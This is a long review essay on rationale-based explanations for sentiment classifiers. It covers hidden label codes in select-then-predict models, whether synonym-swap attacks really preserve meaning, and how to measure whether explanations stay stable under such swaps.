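Few users would accept "jacquot" as a reason, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a version whose rationales look plausible. After $c'$ predicts the label, the selector picks the three most positive or three most negative words to match, based on their distance from lists of known sentiment words. If a review called a film clever, funny and gorgeous but also dull, slow and long, and $c'$ predicted "negative", the selector would pick "dull", "slow" and "long". The reader would see three sensible words but wouldn't learn why the complaints outweighed the praise, which was the only difficult part of the decision.

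The hidden classifier doesn't have to remain a separate component. Developers can train a single network to imitate $c'$ and $s'$ together (distillation), and the result has the same two-part structure as any other rationale model. Zheng and colleagues add that a sufficiently flexible selector could learn this behaviour during normal training without anyone intending it.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people need to understand the selector. Someone who understood it could recognise the hidden decision and reject the model. Without that understanding, accepting a rationale at face value is little different from accepting a label at face value. Researchers already tolerate a classifier that nobody understands, so the paper asks what part of the model is interpretable if the selector is equally opaque. It compares rationales to the internal features that an image network computes just before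 its final step, which also look meaningfully organised but which people rarely treat as an explanation.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a reader can judge whether "dull, slow, long" supports a negative label but can't judge a list of numbers that way. But the three words would support that label no matter what $c'$ had relied on, so the main argument still holds.

### The dominant selector

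Jacovi and Goldberg had already described both versions of the problem. In a *Trojan explanation*, the rationale encodes the label in a way readers don't expect, for example through the position of the highlight, the number of words, or the use of commas for one label and full stops for the other. With a *dominant selector*, the words are readable, but the selector has determined the label for a different reason.

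Their example is a fictional review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, and that the selector has learned to imitate human highlights, which would not include such a word. The selector can then predict "negative" from "Iran" but pass "disappointed" to the classifier, which predicts "negative" from that word's ordinary meaning. The highlight contains no code to detect, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction to positive.

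Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the classifier first predicts a label from the whole review. A selector then picks some words, and a final check confirms that the classifier gives the same label to those words alone. The selected words serve as evidence for a decision the classifier has already made, and the model loses no accuracy because the prediction uses the whole review.

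Zheng and colleagues prefer rationales that come before the prediction. They also object that the check gives the classifier sentences with missing words, which differ from normal text and may produce arbitrary answers. Jacovi and Goldberg train the classifier partly on randomly highlighted texts, which should reduce that problem.

Highlights chosen in this reversed order also satisfy the guarantee of hard selection. Suppose a word swap outside the highlight changes the label for the whole review but leaves the highlight unchanged. The classifier would still give the highlighted words the old label, so the check would fail and the selector would have to choose different words. Because the guarantee holds even when the selector picks the words after the decision, it cannot establish that those words produced the decision.

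### Attempts to constrain the selector

Other researchers keep the original order and change the training. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, start from a code much like the one above: select only the first word for one label and only the last word for the other. They observe that such a code leaves the real evidence among the unselected words. So they add a third network, which tries to predict the label from those leftovers, and they train the selector to make it fail. If $L_p$ is the classifier's loss, $L_c$ the third network's loss and $h$ a required margin, the extra penalty is

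$$\max\{L_p - L_c + h,\ 0\}$$

The penalty is zero when the words outside the rationale predict the label worse than the rationale does by at least $h$. Yu and colleagues prove that a rationale is an optimal solution to the new objective if it is short and continuous, preserves all the information about the label, and leaves too little of that information in the remaining words to predict the label as well.

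They combine this with an *introspective* selector, which first predicts the label from the whole text and then uses its prediction to choose the words. This comes close to building $c'$ into the model on purpose, and they acknowledge that it makes codes more likely unless the third network is there to counteract them. Their results on short beer reviews with two labels bear this out:

| Selector | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the leftovers |
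|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Original design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Original design with third network | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Introspective | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Introspective with third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

A network that read the full text scored 87.1%. The introspective selector alone almost matched it with about eight words per review, even though it left more usable evidence in the unselected words than a random selection did. This pattern would be expected if the selector's choice of words were a code for the label. Adding the third network largely removed the excess evidence, although the label could still be guessed from the unselected words far better than chance.

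Zheng and colleagues think this repair is insufficient. A selector can pass on all the relevant evidence along with the original one- or two-word cue, and the classifier can ignore everything except the cue. The unselected text would then be uninformative, as the penalty requires, and the longer rationale would hide the code better. The proof by Yu and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the information a rationale contains, not the part the classifier uses.

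Training the classifier separately from the selector can keep it from learning a code. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes a method by Jethani and colleagues that first trains the classifier on random selections, which contain no code, and only then trains the selector. The drawback is that the classifier must handle every possible subset of the input. Ellinson and colleagues instead train both parts together but replace the removed parts of the input with randomly drawn values, so that a blank can no longer act as a signal.

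They illustrate the danger of blanks with an example in which ice-cream sales depend only on whether the day is warm. A selector can omit the temperature on every warm day, and the classifier learns that a missing temperature means "warm". Ellinson and colleagues experimented on synthetic data, credit records, images and gene measurements, so their results do not show how well random replacements work in sentences. Neither approach rules out a dominant selector, since a classifier that relies only on the words it receives would still classify "disappointed" as negative.

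### Correlations that the selector creates

Liu and colleagues recently explained how a code can arise without a capable hidden classifier. Suppose that 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain full stops, so the presence of a full stop does not predict the label. If an untrained selector happens to select full stops from 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones, the classifier's best guess when it receives a full stop is "positive". Training then rewards the selector for widening the difference. The association exists only in the selected text, so cleaning the original dataset would not prevent it.

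To demonstrate the effect, they removed accuracy from the selector's objective, so that it picked a random 10% of each beer review. A classifier trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. Another classifier, trained on full reviews, scored only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little real sentiment. However, the first classifier did poorly on new reviews because it had mostly learned coincidences in the training set. The experiment therefore shows how easily a classifier picks up meaningless patterns, but it doesn't show that a selector and classifier had developed a working code.

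Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker, a second selector that picks words from a review to make the classifier give the wrong label. It succeeded very often against standard rationale models. They take this as proof that the classifiers had learned meaningless patterns. But a favourable beer review may contain a genuine complaint, and an attacker that passed only the complaint to the classifier would also succeed.

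Their repair trains the classifier to give both labels equal probability when given the attacker's selections. The attacker's success rate then fell to around 50%, and the rationales agreed better with human highlights than the standard model's did in all nine comparisons on beer reviews. The largest gain in F1 score for agreement was from 48.8 to 57.8. The closer agreement makes the rationales more plausible, and the attacker's lower success rate is some evidence that the classifier relies less on meaningless cues.

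### Do trained models use such codes?

The counterexample proves that the two-part design permits an empty explanation, but not that ordinary training produces one. The evidence on that question is indirect, and none of it comes from word swaps, so it doesn't cover cases where a swap changes the prediction or cases where the prediction stays the same.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the pattern of selected positions, without the words, was enough to predict a trained model's decision. In the one-or-two-word counterexample, this pattern would always be enough. Their tests included FRESH, which trains the selector and classifier separately.

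| Rationale model | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Policy gradient | 59.7% | 69.1% |
| Continuous relaxation | 62.8% | no result |
| FRESH | 52.2% | 54.2% |

The positions carry some information about the label, and more in the jointly trained models. But as Jacovi and Goldberg say, this doesn't prove that the classifiers use it. The words that signal sentiment may fall in different places in positive and negative reviews. On SST-2, the accuracies are also too low for the positions alone to account for most decisions, at least as far as this test's network could decode them.

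Yu and colleagues trained the original design on beer reviews with a strict limit on rationale length, and found that it tended to select colour words. Its rationale for one positive review was "dark-brown/black color", although the review went on to praise a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector used some colours to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative". The model was 76.4% accurate, against 82.3% for a network that read the full text. This gap could mean that the signalling generalises badly or, more simply, that drinkers prefer some colours and the model relied too heavily on that preference.

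A dominant selector is harder to find with such tests because its rationales contain no code. Word swaps are another way to look for one. If replacing a word outside the original rationale, such as "Iran", changes both the rationale and the label, that word affected the decision.

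## Do the word swaps keep the meaning?

A word swap is a fair test only if the new text still means what the old one did, and often it doesn't. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a review in which TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label went from positive to negative. That counts as a successful attack, but negative is the sensible label for a baffling and sappy film, and a highlight that moved to "baffling" would have moved for good reason. In another example, the classifier is plainly wrong to flip its label from negative to positive when "film" becomes "films" in a review beginning "Skip the film".

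*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) tells such cases apart by separating the model's label from the correct label. A model is *fickle* if its label changes when the correct label doesn't, and *obstinate* if its label stays the same when the correct label changes. The paper uses antonyms to produce obstinate cases deliberately, but a bad synonym can have the same effect. A pair of texts with the same prediction may therefore also contain a mistake, which an unchanged highlight would hide.

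### The random swaps of Zheng and colleagues

Zheng and colleagues replace a word in an SST-5 test sentence only if BERT's predictions for that position include one of the word's WordNet synonyms. These synonyms cover all of the word's definitions, not just the one that fits the sentence. The replacement is BERT's top-ranked word, presumably counting only words on the WordNet list. Otherwise BERT would hardly have ranked "be" first as the replacement for "is" in "there just is n't much to laugh at", which is one of their swaps.

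Five graduate students with machine learning experience rated 100 swaps, 20 each, and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. Apparently no two students rated the same swap, so we can't tell how often they would have agreed. The swaps were also not separated by whether the model's prediction changed.

Zheng and colleagues add that the original rationale was still adequate for all 91. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Their printed form shows both sentences, the original rationale and the original prediction, and asks whether the prediction should change. Questions about the rationale follow only if the answer is yes. If the students used the form as printed, those who wanted to keep the prediction had no place to object to the rationale, and the perfect score may just repeat their first answer. (The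 first question is itself awkward. Both models were wrong on more than half of the test sentences, and a student who disagreed with the original prediction had to decide whether correcting it counted as a change.)

Even if the students' judgments of "adequate" are taken at face value, other rationales could be adequate too. In the form's sample question, a review calls the resonances between actor and role "weird" and "not exactly flattering". The model's rationale includes "exactly flattering" but leaves out "not". A rationale that included "not" would be at least as good, so switching to it after a word swap would not be an error. Zheng and colleagues cite the students' judgments to argue that the model should use the same rationale after a swap, but the judgments support only the claim that the old rationale would still have been adequate.

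Their paper also prints ten randomly sampled swaps. Several are acceptable, such as "film" for "cinema". But replacing "volume" with "mass" in "accelerated speed and volume" relies on the wrong sense of "volume", and "not so often bad as bland" does not make the same point as "not so much bad as bland". None of the ten turns praise into criticism, though, so a swap that isn't a true synonym can still pass a check on sentiment.

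Three of the ten swaps only change a word's form, like "is" to "be", probably because WordNet lists words in their dictionary forms, so "have" qualifies as a synonym of "has". Zheng and colleagues print another 14 swaps to illustrate changed rationales, and five of those put a verb into its base form, as in "This road movie give you emotional whiplash". These five keep the meaning but break the grammar, so the selector may have reacted to the error, which is a different weakness from reacting to a synonym.

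Another of the 14 replaces "strong performances" with "solid performances", which is fainter praise. On the five-label scale, that could change the correct label from "very positive" to "positive". Even if the label stays the same, the highlight may rightly move to another word, because "solid" may contribute less to the prediction than "strong" did. A swap that preserves the sentiment should therefore leave the prediction unchanged, but it can still change which words should be highlighted.

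The problem with "mass" has a general cause, which Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured on news reports. They blanked out words that TextFooler had replaced and classified BERT's top 30 guesses for each blank. On average, 0.08 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms in the sense used in the sentence, 0.36 were synonyms in another sense and 0.57 were different forms of the same word. Nearly all the others had none of these relations to the original word. Zheng and colleagues' WordNet filter removes those unrelated words, but because it pools all of a word's definitions, it keeps synonyms in the wrong sense, which outnumber those in the right sense by more than four to one.

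That ratio probably overstates the problem for film reviews, because Chiang and Lee relied on a program to decide which sense of a word each sentence used, WordNet draws very fine distinctions between senses, and BERT's ranking favours words that suit the context. Still, given that ratio, the 91 out of 100 result seems to be about sentiment rather than synonyms.

### Searched swaps fare worse

An attack searches for replacements that fool the classifier, and words that change the meaning often do. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had crowdworkers rate word swaps that four attacks on BERT made in news items and Yelp reviews. Two of the attacks, BERT-Attack and BAE, take their replacements from BERT itself.

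For each attack, they collected 100 word pairs to show on their own and another 100 to show inside a fragment of text. Ten workers rated each isolated pair, and five rated each pair in context. The scale ran from 1 ("strongly disagree" that the swap preserves the meaning) to 7 ("strongly agree"), with 4 as neutral.

| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5, in context |
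|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Every average rating falls on the disagree side of the scale. PWWS's average drops the most when raters see the context, which Hauser and colleagues attribute to WordNet synonyms whose relation to the original word doesn't fit the sentence. Chiang and Lee's count fits that explanation. Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in news reports, 20.2% received a synonym in the right sense and 75.4% received one in a wrong sense. In a film review, "I highly recommend it" could become "I highly urge it".

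An attack usually replaces several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often *all* the replacements in a successful attack would be acceptable. If a share $q$ of single swaps reaches a score of 5 and a proportion $p(i)$ of successful attacks replaces $i$ words, the estimate is

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

With $q = 0.24$, an attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of being valid, but one that replaces three has a chance of only 1.4%. The result was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. TextFooler had flipped BERT's label in 85% of its attempts on news and 90% on Yelp, so an estimate of 4% would leave three or four genuine successes per hundred attempts. (The success rates "below 5%" in the paper's abstract are something else. They come from a classifier with added defences.)

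The estimate assumes that the swaps in a text are independent of each other. Hauser and colleagues think this makes it too high, since a reader who meets several doubtful words is less likely to accept the whole text. But it may also be too low, because some texts have plenty of good synonyms and others have none. If half of all texts had $q = 0.48$ and the other half had $q = 0$, the average would still be 0.24, but 11.5% of two-word attacks would be valid instead of 5.8%. The 4% figure is therefore rough, but it would have to be far too low for most of these attacks to be valid.

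These ratings conflict with earlier ones. Chen and colleagues cite human evaluations, including one by TextFooler's inventors, which found that swapped texts mostly kept their meaning and label. Morris and colleagues suspect the wording of the question explains the conflict, since people asked whether two texts are "similar" may say yes because only a few words differ. When they asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, TextFooler's swaps averaged 3.28 on a five-point scale, close to "not sure". Even a clear question can get unreliable answers. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, so the researchers had to rewrite the instructions.

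### A text can keep its sentiment and lose its meaning

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 participants about sentiment and meaning separately. The participants read short film and business reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. Every altered review had flipped a classifier's label, so this evidence doesn't cover alterations that leave the prediction unchanged.

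Participants labelled 71.86% of the altered texts correctly. The paper concludes that people would put the remaining 28.14% into a different class from the original. But participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the swaps account for only about 17 percentage points of the errors. Accuracy varied greatly between attacks. Participants correctly labelled 85.9% of the texts from TextFooler, which is not significantly below the rate for originals, and 74.8% of those from PWWS. For BAE the rate was 55.4%, little better than chance.

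TextFooler did much worse at preserving meaning. When participants compared its texts with the originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, the average was 2.47 on a scale where 2 stands for "somehow" and 3 for "almost", while the average over all nine attacks was 2.11. So most of TextFooler's label flips are real mistakes by the classifier, as its defenders say, but most of its texts are poor paraphrases, as Hauser and colleagues say. That is acceptable for a study of predictions, but not for a study of whether the highlight stays the same when the meaning does.

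### Bad swaps gather among the changed predictions

Most stability studies discard the pairs in which the prediction changes, which also removes many of the swaps that alter the sentiment. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 random swaps alter the sentiment, in line with the students' judgments of Zheng and colleagues' swaps, and that a classifier changes its label on half of those 90 and on 5% of the other 910. About 91 predictions then change, and half of those changes are correct responses to a new sentiment. The sentiment stays the same in about 95% of the 909 or so pairs with unchanged predictions, compared with half of the pairs with changed predictions and 91% of all pairs.

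*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes et al., 2021) compares word substitutions made by people with those made by automatic attacks. In the study, 43 crowdworkers edited IMDB reviews one word at a time, with live feedback from a classifier, and tried to flip its label without changing the sentiment. Mozes and colleagues then ran automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews, and other people rated the sentiment of the edited reviews.

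| Source of the swaps | Kept its sentiment, prediction changed | Kept its sentiment, prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 93% | 100% |
| Genetic attack | 86% | 98% |
| BAE | 82% | 97% |
| Crowdworkers | 58% | 90% |

The difference is in the same direction in every row, although TextFooler's 100% is uninformative because it is based on the only review whose label TextFooler failed to flip. The figures for TextFooler and BAE may be higher than those of Dyrmishi and colleagues partly because IMDB reviews are long, so a few odd words affect the overall impression less.

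The crowdworkers' 58% is surprising because they could understand what they were editing. Perhaps they tended to replace words that express an opinion. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, found that 22.9% of the words people replaced were in a sentiment dictionary, compared with 16.5% to 21.8% for the automatic attacks. However, the gap is small, and the comparison included only texts that had kept their sentiment.

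*Double Perturbation* (2021) supports the same conclusion. Annotators labelled texts with and without a synonym swap, and their labels stayed the same for 85% of the original texts and 71% of the texts that an attack had first altered to make the classifier vulnerable to the swap.

Anyone who compares explanations before and after a prediction changes therefore has to check those pairs in particular. Stricter limits on the search preserve meaning better, but fewer attacks succeed. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds and added a grammar checker. On single-sentence film reviews, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18 out of 5, where 4 means "agree", while the share of attacks that flipped the label fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

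### Can a program do the checking?

Similarity scores take little compute, and Hauser and colleagues found that higher scores went with better human ratings. But they can't be relied on to catch swaps that change a review's sentiment, which matter most here. TextFooler compares sentences with a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder, and Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with antonyms lowered its similarity score about as much as replacing them with true synonyms.

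Grammar checkers also miss many errors. Chiang and Lee changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to a wrong form, but the checker that Morris and colleagues had used reported only 0.97 errors per sentence. That checker would probably have missed many swaps like "has" to "have".

Large language models are the newest option. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares a language model's judgments of whether two texts mean the same with those of two people, on 150 examples. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The model agreed with each annotator (0.680 and 0.639) at least as closely as the annotators agreed with each other (0.634). However, the examples came from attacks meant to make language models state falsehoods, not from reviews with a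 synonym swapped in. A separate test is needed to show whether a model can detect that "solid" is fainter praise than "strong".

Two careful annotators reached an agreement of only 0.634, so a single rater's verdict on a swap depends partly on who the rater is.

### What a study should report

A study should treat word swaps as meaning-preserving only if people have judged a sample of them in their sentences, because ratings of isolated words would have made PWWS's swaps look better than they are in context. Raters should answer one question about sentiment and another about meaning, including its strength. At least two people should rate each pair, and the study should report their agreement. The sample should also include unaltered texts, to show how often raters disagree with the official label when nothing has changed.

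The results should also be reported separately for changed and unchanged predictions. Zheng and colleagues showed raters the swaps in context but asked only about the prediction, apparently with one rater per swap. Their swaps look gentler than those of any attack, and the sentiment most likely survived in well over 90% of the unchanged predictions they analyse. Their check did not measure how often the meaning stayed close enough to require the same rationale.

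## How to tell whether the explanation or the prediction moved

If a swap keeps the meaning but the highlight looks different afterwards, the difference may come from the model, the explanation method, or the way the researcher compared the two highlights. A low stability score does not separate these causes. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this for the model and the method. A few checks can help to tell all three apart.

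### Three measures and an invented example

Of the three common measures of stability, the top-word change rate needs no formula. For two rankings of the same $n$ words, the other two are

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2} \qquad\qquad \text{top-}k\text{ overlap} = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}$$

where $C$ and $D$ count the word pairs in the same and in opposite orders, and $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the top $k$ words before and after the swap.

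Papers use these names loosely. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a "top-5 overlap" that is a Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. Two five-word lists that share four words have an overlap of 4/5, or 0.8, but a Jaccard index of 4/6, or 0.67.

Details like this matter a lot, as an invented example shows. In it, a classifier adds up one number per word and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. The phrase "a very bad sign" comes from Chen and Ji, but the numbers are hypothetical.

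| | a | very | bad / wicked | sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a very bad sign" | 0 | −0.1 | −2.0 | +0.2 | −1.9 (negative) |
| "a very wicked sign" | 0 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 (positive) |

Nothing about this model is hidden. One word's contribution went from −2.0 to +0.5, the others stayed the same, and the label changed. Yet the measures give different results depending on how the researcher ranks the words:

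| Ranking | Top word | Top-2 overlap | Tau, all words | Tau without the swapped word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By size, ignoring the sign | bad → wicked | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| By support for "positive" | sign → wicked | 1 of 2 | 0 | 1 |
| By support for the predicted label | bad → wicked | 1 of 2 | 0 | −1 |

In the table, "bad" and "wicked" count as the same word. If they counted as different words, the top word would change in every row. A paper could correctly report a tau of 1, 0 or −1 for this pair, so the number means little unless the paper also states whether the ranking uses signs, which label it explains and whether the swapped word counts as the same word.

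Tau has another weakness in longer texts because it counts every pair of words equally. A 19-word sentence contains 171 word pairs. If only four words matter to the prediction, 105 of those pairs consist of two unimportant words. Suppose the four important words keep their places at the top of the ranking and the other 15 are shuffled randomly. Tau would average 66/171, or 0.39, although a user who sees only the top four would notice no difference.

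Small differences in importance tend to produce unstable ranks. *Shapley in Context* (2026) repeated its explanations of a language model's reading of financial texts because the model's answers could vary between calls. The ranks were very stable when the average scores were far apart and fluctuated slightly when they were close. Reporting tau together with top-k overlap therefore makes sense.

### Explain the same text twice

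Before blaming a synonym for a changed explanation, a researcher should rerun the explanation method on the original text. For a fixed model with repeatable output, integrated gradients and leave-one-out give the same scores every time, but LIME's scores can vary because it creates altered copies of the text at random. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one record from a breast cancer dataset and got different lists of the five most important features.

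*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) gives a formula for this check. If $u$ is the explanation of a text $x$ and $u^1, \dots, u^M$ are reruns with different random seeds, then

$$\text{repeatability}(x, u) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{sim}(u, u^m)$$

where "sim" is any measure of similarity. The seed is the number that starts a program's random generator. Using the same seed every time doesn't remove the noise. It only makes the program repeat one random draw, so that reruns no longer reveal how much another draw would have changed.

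*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) provides the most useful baseline for sentiment. They used LIME to explain three classifiers of IMDB reviews: BERT, the smaller DistilBERT, and the related RoBERTa. They then measured how many of the top five words remained after a rerun on the same text, after random word swaps, and after swaps chosen by a search meant to disturb the explanation. The search could not replace the top words themselves and had to keep the predicted label, so its results concern unchanged predictions.

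| Share of top-5 words kept | Same text | Random swaps | Searched swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| BERT | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| RoBERTa | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The first column shows that LIME displaced 17% of BERT's top words even on unchanged text. Without that column, random synonyms would seem to have displaced a fifth of them. Random swaps added at most four percentage points, and nothing for DistilBERT. Even for the searched swaps, LIME's own noise could account for more than half of the loss.

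The amount of noise depends on the number of altered copies. When Burger and colleagues varied this number between 1,000 and 7,000, the explanations were on average 71.5% similar to those from the default of 5,000 for IMDB reviews, and 84.0% similar for short descriptions of medical symptoms. Below about 4,000 copies, even slight changes in the number made a large difference to the IMDB explanations.

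Yin and colleagues chose between 100 and 800 copies for their LIME explanations. This may be enough for SST-2's short sentences, but their Yelp reviews average 120 words. Some of the instability they found in LIME could therefore be noise, although Burger and colleagues used different texts and a different similarity measure.

A search for bad swaps also amplifies noise, because it tries many candidates and keeps the one whose explanation changes most, and that change may be due to chance. Yin and colleagues included a baseline that assigns importance at random. Two random rankings have an average correlation of 0, but after the search this baseline scored −0.343 for BERT on SST-2.

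A single rerun is therefore too lenient a comparison for a swap chosen by search. One remedy is to explain the selected text again with new seeds after the search ends. If most of the change disappears, the search found noise rather than a damaging synonym.

### Record the score and separate the pairs

A large drop in the model's confidence can by itself change an explanation, even if the label stays the same. Suppose the additive classifier converts its total into a probability with the logistic function, and "clever" adds 1.0 to the total. In a review with a total of 5, deleting "clever" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.993 to 0.982. If swapping another word reduces the total to 0.5, deleting "clever" lowers the probability from 0.622 to 0.378. The leave-one-out score of "clever" is now about 22 times as high, although the word still adds 1.0 to the total.

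In this model every word's score grows, but the ranking of the words stays the same. Measuring the distance between the raw scores would make the change look large. Readers can recognise such cases if researchers publish the shift in probability along with the label.

Readers can also check whether a study kept to its own limits, but only if the paper prints how much the probability changed. Yin and colleagues allow BERT's probability to change by at most 0.1, but two of the BERT examples they print show changes of 0.12 and 0.15. Both overshoots are small, and they may occur because the program keeps replacing words until it exceeds the limit.

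Once the scores are recorded, results should be reported separately for pairs whose prediction changed and pairs whose prediction stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues show why in a study that used leave-one-out to explain the predictions of BERT, RoBERTa and four large language models on SST-2, IMDB and a set of news articles. They altered the texts with typos, deletions, reordering, synonyms, and translation into German and back.

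For the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, one of the language models, the top word changed in 14.7% of all pairs and in 12.5% of the pairs with unchanged predictions. These figures are close because the prediction stayed the same in 96.1% of pairs. To produce the overall average, the top word must have changed in roughly 70% of the remaining pairs. This estimate relies on averages over the three datasets, and most of the alterations were not synonym swaps, but the top word still changed much more often when the prediction changed.

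An unchanged label is informative only if the model can change its label at all. In the same study, RoBERTa's labels were 100.0% consistent on all three datasets, even though some of the alterations deleted a fifth of the words. Either RoBERTa was remarkably robust or it gave nearly every text the same label. Accuracy figures would settle which, but Zhang and colleagues give none for RoBERTa.

Two more of their choices can make explanations look more stable than they are. At the lowest setting, their program replaces 5% of the words with synonyms, rounded down, so it replaces none in a 19-word sentence. The "altered" text is then identical to the original, and its explanation cannot change. Their program also breaks ties in favor of the leftmost word. If a model is so confident that deleting any one word leaves its probability unchanged, all words tie and the first word ranks highest both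 before and after the substitution. A study should exclude pairs in which no word was replaced and report how many ties occurred.

### Explain the same label

When the prediction changes, the researcher has to choose which label to explain. Yin and colleagues always explain the label the model gave the original text. Zhang and colleagues' formula uses the label predicted for each text. The two choices are equivalent when the prediction stays the same, but they can produce opposite results when it changes.

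In the invented example, when both texts are explained for the label "negative", the top word changes from "bad" to "very". "Very" contributes −0.1 in both texts and reaches the top only because "wicked", which replaced "bad", falls to the bottom. When each text is explained for its own predicted label, the swapped word stays on top, but the other three words reverse their order because support for "negative" counts against "positive".

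Explaining the same label before and after a substitution is better for finding out what changed in the model, because both explanations then concern the same quantity. But users normally see an explanation of the predicted label, so a study of what users experience should explain that label. When the substitution changes the prediction, it is best to report both kinds of explanation.

### Match each word with its replacement

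A comparison that treats a synonym as a new word will show a change even if nothing has moved. If a substitution replaces two of five important words with synonyms that have exactly the same importance, the old and new lists share three of seven distinct words, so the Jaccard index is 3/7, or 0.43. A researcher using 0.5 as the minimum for stability would call this explanation unstable.

In *Improving Robustness Estimates in Natural Language Explainable AI*, Burger (2025) used a search to find word swaps that changed a DistilBERT classifier's explanations but not its predictions. The search generated 1,200 swapped texts from a dataset of tweets and another 1,200 from descriptions of symptoms. A swap counted as successful if the similarity between the explanations for the original and swapped texts fell below a threshold.

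He then recalculated the similarities, giving partial credit for synonyms. If a swap replaces "worried" with "alarmed", the two words count as a partial match, in proportion to the similarity of their embeddings. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded at a 50% threshold, before and after this correction.

| Similarity measure | Tweets | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 88% → 0% | 98% → 8% |
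| Spearman's footrule | 83% → 2% | 92% → 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$ | 7% → 0% | 8% → 0% |
| "Kendall" | 100% → 86% | 100% → 96% |

Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved between two rankings. Rank-biased overlap compares the top word in each ranking, then the top two, the top three and so on, and takes a weighted average of the results. The weights shrink further down the list, at a rate set by a parameter $p$ between 0 and 1. With $p = 0.5$, the comparison of the top words alone receives half the weight, and the correction made no difference at this threshold.

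Nearly all the apparent instability disappeared for the Jaccard index and the footrule. The search did not use the correction, and Burger expects that a search that did would have found even fewer successes. Neither dataset concerns sentiment, but the Jaccard index is calculated the same way for film reviews.

The formula Burger calls Kendall's tau counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, whereas the standard tau counts pairs of words in opposite orders. If the last of ten words moves to the top, every position differs and his similarity is 0, but the standard tau is 0.6. The last row is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for his conclusion that Kendall's tau is useless for this purpose.

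One of his examples shows the difference. A patient reports feeling "really sick", having a rash and being "worried". The swaps change "really sick" to "real sickly" and "worried" to "alarmed". Before the swaps, the seven most important words are, in order, "rash", "body", "worried", "really", "sick", "feeling" and "over". Afterwards they are "body", "rash", "alarmed", "feeling", "sickly", "over" and "real". His formula gives a similarity of 0. If each replacement counts as the word it replaced, only five of the 21 word pairs change order, and the standard tau is 11/21, or 0.52.

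Partial credit is a problem for sentiment because, with the ordinary embeddings that Burger uses, replacing "good" with "bad" could also earn credit. Partial credit also mixes up the quality of the synonym with the stability of the explanation. If people have already confirmed that a swap keeps the meaning, it is simpler to count the replacement as the same word, as Chen & Ji and Ju et al. do.

Matching words also requires comparing each text with its own swapped version. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, propose a stability score that instead compares *different* reviews with the same label. They explain each review's prediction with SHAP, which averages a word's effect on the prediction over many combinations of the other words. The score is the average cosine similarity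 between these explanations, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 an unrelated one.

For BERT on SST-2 test sentences, the score was 0.1097. Replacing words with WordNet synonyms, each with a probability of 20%, lowered it to 0.0945. Low values are expected, since one positive review may praise the acting and another the music. More importantly, the score can stay the same even when the explanations change completely. Suppose the explanations of two two-word reviews are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the substitutions turn them into (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both explanations have reversed, but their similarity to each other is still 0.

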